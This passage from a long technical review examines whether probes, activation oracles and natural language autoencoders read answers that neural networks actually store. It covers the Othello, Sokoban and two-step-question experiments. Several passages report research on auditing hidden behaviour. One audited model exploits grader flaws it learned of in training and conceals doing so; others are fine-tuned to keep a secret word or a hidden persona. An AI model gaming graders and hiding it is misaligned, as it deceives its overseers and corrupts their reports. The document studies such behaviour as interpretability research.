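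The probe for phrase starts was right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the same answer, yet BERT did just as well without this information. Across all the properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage that removal caused. The evidence that BERT uses a property is clearest for parts of speech, where removal did far more harm than deleting random dimensions. The evidence is weak for grammatical relations, because removing them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which ruins its performance whichever dimensions are deleted.

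As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for broad parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so they had removed more than the grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that two newer removal methods pass control tests that Elazar and colleagues' method fails. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets a stricter standard for complete removal, which requires that a probe then assign equal probability to every value of the property.

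Removing linear directions can leave information intact if it is encoded non-linearly. In the earlier network with 20 uncombined bits, for example, the method would find no linear direction that predicts their parity, so it would remove nothing.

### A network that plays Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million random legal games, each given only as a list of squares. The network never saw a board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games, since the error rate was still only 0.02%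 when they left out every game that began with one of the four opening moves.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% or more on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, but about 25% on the untrained network.

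The probe's hidden layer might have computed the board rather than read it from the network, so Li and colleagues edited the network's activations until the probe's output showed one disc with its colour changed. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. Over 1,000 boards, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network could not have seen those boards in training, so this is good evidence that it uses the board encoded in its activations to choose moves.

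In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board if each disc was labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Earlier, a non-linear probe had seemed necessary. With the new labels, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% when discs were labelled black or white. Edits also became simpler. Adding one fixed direction to the activations at each layer changed a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding another erased a disc with an average of 0.02.

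The earlier parity example explains the difference. Black moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so a disc's colour depends on two bits: whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether the turn is odd. If 1 means "mine", "odd turn" and "white",

white = mine ⊕ odd turn.

A weighted sum can't compute this even if both bits are easy to read. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 75% of the time, as the linear probe was.

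An answer can therefore seem spread across the network just because the question uses the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues give another example, a network that computes gravity and stores the square of a distance. A linear probe would struggle to find the distance but would find its square. "Is the diamond in the vault?" could also be the wrong way to describe what the vault's predictor stores. The Othello researchers knew the true board in every game, so they could try different descriptions and see which worked. The vault's owner can do this only for events that people understand, and a description that works for those may fail for a theft they don't understand.

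Other studies support the finding itself. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game all learned the layout of the board.

### Plans in a Sokoban-playing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. The agent has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of an 8-by-8 board, and updates them three times before each move.

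For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". The smallest probes used only the 32 activations for that square, while larger ones also used those for the eight surrounding squares. Both sizes did far better than probes given only the board. Including the neighbouring squares considerably improved the probes given the board but hardly improved those given the agent's activations, so the agent mostly stores this information separately for each square. Combining the single-square predictions for the whole board gives a connected route for the agent and the boxes, sometimes with a step missing.

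The plan takes time to form. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates, the probes predicted its later actions more accurately. A probe applied too early can therefore miss an answer that the network is about to compute.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route, and added to the relevant square the direction for the first step of the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random directions of similar size. When the choice was about where to push a box, the edit worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions. Random disturbances therefore sometimes divert the agent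 too, but much less reliably.

### Crediting the network and the probe separately

An intervention tests whether a network uses certain activations, but researchers may also want to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the network has learned. Jin and Rinard (2024) studied this in *Latent Causal Probing* with a language model trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text contained each program and the robot's surroundings at the start and end, but not the states in between. The probes had to recover facts about those states, such as the robot's position and direction.

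For comparison, they imagined a world in which the commands had different meanings: "turn right" turned the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward and "move" turned it right. They trained a second probe on the same network's activations to predict the states that would follow under these meanings. The rules are just as simple as the real ones, but the network never learned them, so

network's contribution = accuracy for the real meanings − accuracy for the altered meanings.

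A positive difference shows that the network contributes something if the altered task is at least as easy as the real one in two comparisons. In the first, each task's probe reads a network trained under that task's rules. In the second, each probe reads a network trained under the other task's rules. Swapping the meanings of commands meets this condition because the two tasks are symmetric. The method improves on random labels because a probe that computes the states by a short rule can also learn the altered rule.

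The difference was positive for every type of probe, but much smaller than the probes' raw accuracy. For states after six to ten commands, lengths at which the model had seen final states in training, the largest probe was about 51% accurate and the difference was about 15 points. For shorter and longer sequences, accuracy was higher, about 58%, but the difference was only about 7 points. The probe itself doesn't account for all of the remaining accuracy, because knowing the robot's starting position helps under either set of meanings.

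The result depends on the choice of altered meanings. When Jin and Rinard only swapped left and right, the difference was close to zero because the two sets of states were too similar, so they don't treat a failed comparison as evidence that the network learned nothing. The method also requires knowing what the data would have looked like under different rules, which is easy for a small programming language but hard for the physics of a vault. Even a positive result doesn't show that the network uses what it has learned.

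### The non-linear representation dilemma

Many researchers hoped interventions would settle the old dispute about how powerful a probe should be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same dispute arises when researchers can choose any map between a network and the variables it is supposed to contain.

Their work concerns causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effect as changing the matching variables in the algorithm. In one of their tasks, a network sees four items and must report whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". A natural algorithm computes

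L = (x₁ equals x₂), R = (x₃ equals x₄), output = (L equals R).

To test for L, researchers run the network on two inputs, one where L is true and one where it is false. They replace the part of the first run's activations that supposedly holds L with the same part from the second run, and check that the output flips. L may not have its own neurons, so they first use a reversible map φ to rewrite the activations h in new coordinates, some of which stand for L:

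h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the coordinates for L taken from the second input).

They train φ so that as many swaps as possible give the output the algorithm predicts. If φ can be any reversible map, Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect φ exists for any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
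- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network already solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the activations always identify the input, so the map can compute what the algorithm would output. Under the third, it can then produce activations that make the network give that output. Such a map could make the vault predictor's first layer appear to represent where the diamond is, even though that layer has only copied the camera footage and the actions.

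This also happens in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. Complex maps passed more than 80% of swaps on a small network with random weights. On untrained language models, they passed almost every swap for a task that requires identifying who receives an object in a sentence.

Restricting φ to linear maps blocks the proof, because a linear map can't carry out an arbitrary algorithm. In the sentence task, the success of linear maps roughly followed the language model's progress during training, though it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy. The restriction makes sense only if the network stores the relevant variables linearly, since a linear map may miss a variable stored in a non-linear code. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small networks sometimes use such codes, but that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored that way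 in a large pretrained language model.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because some combine unrelated features to imitate a variable that researchers expect to find. In one grammar task, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Testing on new inputs gives some protection, but only if they differ from the training data in a way that matters. In the sentence task, the complex maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

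The Othello and Sokoban results are less vulnerable to this problem. Those researchers trained their probes only to predict the board or the agent's future moves, and then tested whether edits changed the output correctly. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the edits succeed, so the maps could much more easily have computed the algorithm themselves.

### What an edit shows about a missing answer

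If an answer is spread over many activations and the network uses it, changing those activations together should change the output, as in the Othello experiments. If the answer's location varies with the input, a researcher has to find it before changing it. In the earlier network with 1,024 slots and an address, editing one fixed slot would affect the output on only about 0.1% of inputs, and a researcher could easily conclude that the network ignored the answer. Using the address to choose which slot to edit would work on every input.

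If the network has not derived the answer, an edit can only change the information the answer would follow from. Suppose the predictor stores the coordinates of the diamond and the walls but never compares them. Moving the diamond's coordinates from inside the walls to outside changes the predicted footage, but so does moving them the same distance within the room. The test therefore shows only that the predictor uses the coordinates, not that it uses the answer "inside the vault".

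An intervention can succeed even when the network doesn't determine the answer. In the earlier chain example, the network learned from footage alone how the barrier affects the picture. Suppose one probe fills in the missing numbers and reads the chance that the diamond is there as 0.2 + 0.7b, where b is the chance that the barrier drops in time. Editing b from 0.3 to 0.5 raises this reading from 41% to 55%. The chance that the camera shows a diamond rises from 68.45% to 74.75%, exactly as this probe predicts. A rival probe built on the assumption that the camera is always right predicts the same change in the picture but reads the final chance that the diamond is there as 74.75%, so the edit can't show which probe is right.

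A network may also have backup copies of an answer. If it stores whether the diamond is present in two places, and later layers need only one of them, removing either copy alone has no effect. Testing ten suspected places one at a time would therefore find nothing, but testing all 45 pairs would reveal both copies.

Trained networks compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that switching off one attention layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures such compensation by comparing a component's direct contribution to the right answer's score with the drop in that score when the component is removed. If a component adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces some of this compensation to components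 that already push against the removed one in the intact network and whose opposition weakens once it is gone, so that part may not be a response to damage.

Something similar happened in the Othello network. After Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at one layer, the next layer could change it back, so they repeated the edit at every later layer. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers to change the network's moves reliably.

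A network can also have another way to make a prediction without the full answer. From about the middle of an Othello game, the network often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover the whole board. This happened even when the researchers counted only the squares that made those moves legal. But editing the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still changed the moves it predicted, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

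## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

Each probe in the experiments so far reads a property that a researcher chose in advance. A language model that takes activations as input can answer new questions in ordinary words, so it comes much closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described. Because it also has a full language model's knowledge and reasoning ability, it may give a correct answer that the network under study, called the target, did not compute.

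### How activations become answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) start with two copies of the language model Llama-3-8B, a target and a "decoder". They run the target on some text, record its activations at layer 15 and insert them at the start of the decoder, followed by a question. They then train the decoder further to produce the right answer.

Training a decoder to answer questions about activations requires texts for which the right answers are known. Pan and colleagues had another language model write instructions such as "imagine you are a pirate", each with a user's message and a reply that followed the instruction. The model then wrote questions and answers about each conversation, such as how the assistant will speak. The dataset has 16,732 examples. A decoder that saw the activations for the instruction could copy its words, so in some examples the decoder received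 only the activations for the text after the instruction. These still contain information about the instruction, because a transformer's activations at each word depend on earlier words.

In one test, the decoder was given activations for a phrase like "players such as LeBron James" and asked to name the sport. It was right about 70% of the time across six kinds of fact, compared with averages of 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes, an earlier method that inserts activations into a model without training it to read them. In another test, the target model had hidden instructions to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. Given only activations from the user's messages, the decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the whole conversation.

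*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a more general reporter on about a million examples. Of these, 64,000 come from the LatentQA data and 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other 600,000, the reporter has to produce the words just before or after the place in the text where the activations came from. These examples need no labels, so researchers can generate them from any text.

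The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector v, the list of numbers from one layer at one word. After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add v to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h.

The best-known test by Karvonen and colleagues is a secret-word game with 20 versions of the language model Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a different word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word does not appear in the fine-tuning data. The researchers told each version to reveal its word, recorded its activations on that prompt, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It did better when given only the activation from the point where the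 reply begins. The researchers had trained the oracle only on activations from the original model, before this fine-tuning.

### Two ways to be right without reading the answer

The target has only about half its layers left after layer 15, while the LatentQA decoder can use all of its layers on the same activations. Pan and colleagues inserted the activations early to give the decoder as many steps as possible to process them. The extra processing helps the decoder find an answer that is spread out or changes location, but it also lets the decoder derive an answer that the target has not derived. If the activations held the coordinates of the diamond and the walls, the decoder could compare them itself.

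The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers worked on activation oracles, raises the same concern in its summary of the work. A target model may represent several clues about a user without having inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from might infer this from those clues.

A reporter can also recover the text that the target read and answer from the reporter's own knowledge, a shortcut known as text inversion. Activations usually determine the input, as noted in the information-theoretic argument about probes, and in most of its training examples the oracle has to produce nearby words. This reporter resembles the human simulator because it relies on the evidence the target received rather than on what the target concluded from it.

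### Testing for privileged information

In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) test whether reporters take these shortcuts. They call information privileged if you can get it by inspecting the target's internals but not by prompting the target. They describe two scenarios in which a reporter correctly names the country that someone called Alice comes from. In the preferred scenario, the target's activations encode the country and the reporter reads it from them. In the other, the reporter recovers the text about Alice and answers from its own knowledge, which earns the same score.

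They therefore repeated the test of six kinds of fact with an ordinary copy of the language model, which received the original text and no activations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The decoder's score is therefore not evidence that it read the target's knowledge. To check that a text could be recovered from its activations, Li and colleagues trained another model to do this on 8.8 million passages. An ordinary Llama model that answered from the reconstructed texts also averaged 64%, so the activations contain enough of the text to account for the decoder's whole score.

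The next tests used facts that only the target had learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, type of music and board game. In the basic version, these details fitted stereotypes about the person's name. The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time, but a model given only the names, without activations, was right 36% of the time.

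When the details were shuffled among the people, stereotypes no longer helped. The decoder was right at most 8% of the time on each of the five kinds of favourite. Its answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was relying mainly on its own associations. In a final version with made-up people and details, the decoder scored zero on everything.

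In a larger version of this last dataset, a linear probe trained on activations for 160 people was right 25% of the time on 40 others, where guessing would give 10%. The decoder still scored zero, even after Li and colleagues had trained it on biographies from the same invented world. The activations therefore contained some information that the decoder missed but a much simpler method could find, although the probe's accuracy was low.

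### The defence from fine-tuned secrets

Karvonen and colleagues reply that oracles with broader training can recover facts that exist only in the target's parameters. They rebuilt the shuffled test with 100 invented people, and the targets' only input was "My name is" followed by a name. The oracles for three open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

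The activations may not have contained much for the oracle to read. The open targets answered more than 80% of direct questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. For two of the three, the oracle did better on yes-or-no questions than the target itself. It may have read "hockey" from the activations and compared it with the sport in the question, a step the target often failed to carry out. In that case, the oracle would have read the fact from the activations but worked out the final answer partly by itself.

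The secret-word game is stronger evidence. Every version of the target receives the same demand, so a reporter that used only the text would make the same guesses for all of them. With 20 different words, its accuracy could average at most 5%. The oracle's 21% must therefore come partly from the activations, and the oracle could not have learned during its own training which word belonged to which version.

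However, the oracle could be inferring the word in this game rather than reading it directly. A model about to hint at "moon" might represent night, tides and orbits, and the oracle could guess the word from these as a human player would. The target also needs its word to choose hints, so success here is little evidence that the oracle can find answers the target doesn't need to work out. Karvonen and colleagues warn that these models were fine-tuned much more narrowly than real ones.

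### Same words, different states

Another way to detect text inversion is to keep the words the same and change the target's state. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, wrote 25 pairs of problems in which one version lacked a necessary fact. They then collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the target's reasoning about both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and it never correctly identified what was missing. The test rests on the assumption that the target had registered the missing fact's absence by the time it produced these phrases. If it had not, the results would not show that the oracle failed to read the target's state.

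They also asked the oracle why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. This fell to about 5% once they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. When they edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, every answer that correctly gave the new cause repeated a keyword from just before the words whose activations the oracle received. The oracle did better in a test where they pushed the target's activations slightly towards the idea of a pirate. It detected the change even when another language model could not detect it from the target's writing.

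Another control is to run the reporter without activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle built from the Chinese model Qwen3 what Qwen3 was hiding about politically sensitive topics. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. It had the same knowledge as Qwen3, and its fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to train oracles not to take this shortcut. They had another language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They also found that some oracles answer "no" by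 default. On one test of whether a model was deferring to its user, an oracle was 50% accurate, but 83% of the time it gave "yes" a higher score for a deferential case than for an ordinary one.

Questions about later reasoning discourage text inversion but may reward a different shortcut. An oracle that starts as a copy of its target could continue the target's reasoning from the activations and report a conclusion the target had not yet reached.

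Repeated sampling helps identify which answers are reliable. On the secret-word game, one of Bauer and colleagues' oracles was right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of those. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, likewise found that agreement among twenty samples was the best measure of confidence for free-text answers. But agreement doesn't show where an answer came from, since an oracle that always makes the same inference will also give consistent answers.

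An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that stopped reporting a concept after being fine-tuned on it. A linear probe could still find the concept inside those oracles, and an oracle without the extra fine-tuning could name it.

### Training descriptions by reconstruction

Labelled questions limit what a reporter can learn. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid them by training two models together. A verbalizer turns one activation vector into a short description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the vector from the description alone. They measure success as

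1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean vector),

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the mean. Their verbalizers for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Training begins with descriptions in which Claude guesses what a model reading a text might be attending to. Without this start, the verbalizer produced nonsense.

This method needs no leading questions, and unsupported claims should be of little use to the reconstructor, but the objective can still reward inference. For example, the verbalizer could summarize a dozen separate clues as "The user is Irish", and the reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase back into the clues. The description would then score well even if the target model had never concluded that the user is Irish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more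 than the activation encodes, although they expect this to be limited because it sees only a single vector. They also note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests of whether descriptions recover known facts.

An activation can be reconstructed well even from a false description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* repeats the training on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but starts from deliberately false descriptions. The reconstruction score ended at 0.68, against 0.70 with normal descriptions, although 99.3% of the verbalizer's claims were implausible. One likely reason the scores were so close is that the false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Even after normal training, only 7.6% of claims were plausible. The Claude verbalizers were more accurate, especially about general themes. Šekrst and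 Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also found cases where reconstruction depended on wording whose content was false.

Editing a description gives a more demanding test. In one experiment, Claude's instructions indicated a reward for even numbers. The user asked for an odd number, but Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and converted both versions back into vectors. When they added the difference between the vectors to Claude's activations, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld object that the added vector may act like a new instruction. They think the result shows that the edited state affects Claude's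 choice, but not that the state was a belief about the reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also audited a model whose training data included synthetic documents about an invented research paper that supposedly listed flaws in the automated graders used to train AI. The model exploited these flaws and concealed doing so. AI agents that could use a verbalizer sometimes discovered this without seeing the training data. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters already contained the secret.

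Later work uses better controls. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that verbalizers trained on an original model work almost as well on lightly fine-tuned versions, so a verbalizer does not have to start from a model that holds the secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies such verbalizers to secret-word models. The same text produced a different answer for each of three models with different secrets, which text inversion cannot explain.

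*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares how well a model can identify hidden facts, such as the native language of someone writing in English, from descriptions of activations and from the original text. Qwen3-8B was more accurate when given the descriptions for almost all of 32 ways of asking. The descriptions therefore reveal information that ordinary questions miss, but the verbalizer itself may have inferred the writer's native language.

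### What a convincing test would need

To show that a reporter reads an answer from the target, a test should meet three conditions. The answer must not already be stored in the reporter, it must not be inferable from the text, and the target's behaviour must depend on it. Few tests so far meet all three.

| Test | Reporter lacks the answer | Text doesn't reveal it | Target's behaviour depends on it |
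|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about athletes and countries, Pan and colleagues | No | No | Not tested |
| Shuffled biographies, Karvonen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | For direct questions, but hardly for yes-or-no ones |
| Secret word, Karvonen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its choice of hints |
| Reward for even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, according to the edits |
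| Audit for a hidden motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, through its training |

The secret-word game does best, but it shows only that the word affects the target's hints in general. A stricter version would replace the activations the oracle reads with those from a model whose word is "tree". The oracle's answer and the target's hints should then both change to match the new word.

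Even this would not rule out that the oracle inferred the answer itself. Suppose a target model is fine-tuned on two separate facts: the diamond is in case 4, and case 4 is in the vault. An oracle trained before this fine-tuning reports that the diamond is in the vault. The oracle could not have learned this from its own training, but it might have read the two facts from the target's activations and combined them.

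A researcher could check whether the oracle is combining the facts itself by training a second target that knows both facts but fails whenever a task requires combining them. If the oracle gives the same confident answer for both targets, it is probably combining them itself. Even if a vault owner only cares that the answer is right, they would then be relying on the oracle's reasoning as well as the target's knowledge, including in cases where nobody can check either.

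## What experiments show about unstored answers in trained networks

A language model can learn that the diamond is in case 4 and that case 4 is in the vault, yet fail when someone asks whether the diamond is in the vault. Researchers study such failures with two-step questions that the model must answer without writing out any reasoning. These questions give the clearest experimental examples of underived answers, because researchers can check separately that the model knows each fact.

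### Two-step questions

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine", and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. They wrote 82,020 such questions for six Llama and Pythia models. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer with part of the wording missing, since it might have guessed or memorised those answers.

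They then used Patchscopes, the method that inserts activations into a model without training it to read them, to look for the link, Lennon, at the word "Imagine". They found the link in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, they found the link 46% of the time for both right and wrong answers. But the link first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong.

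The delay matters because a transformer's layers don't all hold the same facts. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may be unable to retrieve his wife's name. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. For 32% to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This count is generous because a single success was enough, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs to try.

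Patchscopes also recovered the final answer, such as Yoko Ono, in 33% to 65% of the cases where the model gave a wrong one. The model may have computed the answer without outputting it. But Patchscopes runs the activations through the model's layers again, and this extra pass could have completed the second step instead.

When a model answers a two-step question correctly, it can be using the intermediate fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Earlier, in *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), Sakarvadia inserted a missing intermediate fact into the activations of GPT-2 models and raised the probability of the right answer by up to 424%.

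Anthropic's July 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looked more generally for such intermediate results. It identifies directions in the activations that make a model more likely to use a particular word, now or later. When the researchers suppressed these directions, models still wrote fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning. The method covers only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss intermediate results that don't.

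### How far newer models get

How often a model can combine two facts to answer a question depends heavily on the kind of link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the link was a country but only 5% when it was a year.

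Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

Recent models do much better on facts they learned in ordinary training. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), a typical question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off written reasoning, so there is a small chance that it sometimes used hidden written reasoning.

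Gemini 3 Pro's scores came from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the numbers, it scored 46% and 18%. The numbers contain no information about Tesla, so the improvement probably came from the extra computation. The same model can therefore work out an answer on one run that it leaves underived on another.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compared two of OpenAI's models on 24 longer puzzles. In four of the puzzles, the model had to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in that person's surname and name the element with that atomic number. These four differed only in how they described Belgrade.

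| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra can evidently work out the element from the name "Belgrade", but often fails when it has to identify Belgrade first. Subramani puts its limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, used few prompts, and measured only the models' answers. Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from looping (passing activations through the same layers more than once). OpenAI instead says the model is simply more intelligent.

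Smaller models struggle even when the prompt contains every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for a birth year that required combining two of these facts. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens (words or word fragments), reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. On questions that needed only one of the facts, every model was at least 99.1% accurate.

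### Why the second step can fail

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts, each linking one symbol to another. The training data included every fact by itself, but only some facts were also combined in two-step questions. The network could later answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in a combination during training. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance.

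The lower layers identified the link correctly in both cases, so the problem was in the upper layers. In a one-step question, the lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only need to pass it on. A single linear map reproduced the upper layers' computation almost perfectly. Training on separate facts had therefore never taught the upper layers to use a link to look up another fact.

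Zhang and colleagues fixed this in two ways. They gave the upper layers extra training on single facts presented as activations, which greatly improved accuracy on the questions the network had failed. They also built a looped version, in which the top four layers shared their parameters with the bottom four, so the network could also use what it had learned in the lower layers for the second step. This version succeeded on every type of two-step question.

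An owner who finds that a language model has missed a conclusion could often ask it to reason in writing. A reporter that sees only the activations from one pass has to do the missing step itself. For the Yoko Ono question, it would also need the fact about Lennon's wife, which is in the model's parameters but may not appear in the activations.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned a fact in one direction can also fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 pairs of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" The model named the celebrity's parent about 79% of the time but the parent's child only 33% of the time. When models were trained on invented facts in only one order, their accuracy in the other order was close to random guessing.

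*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every statement implies its reverse. "A dog is an animal" doesn't imply that an animal is a dog. A model's failure to infer the reverse counts as a missing answer only when the reverse follows from the original statement.

When the answer does follow from what the model stores, it is underived, and a search can recover it. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a reporter could ask the model who each celebrity's mother is and stop when her name comes up. With a million candidates, this could take a million runs of the model. Working backwards can require a long search, as it can for inference in a Bayes net.

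The reverse link may be absent from the parameters. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer trained on facts in one direction only. After training, the parameters that would answer the reversed questions are zero, so the network scores the right name no higher than any wrong one. A probe on the activations for the reversed question therefore could not recover the answer.

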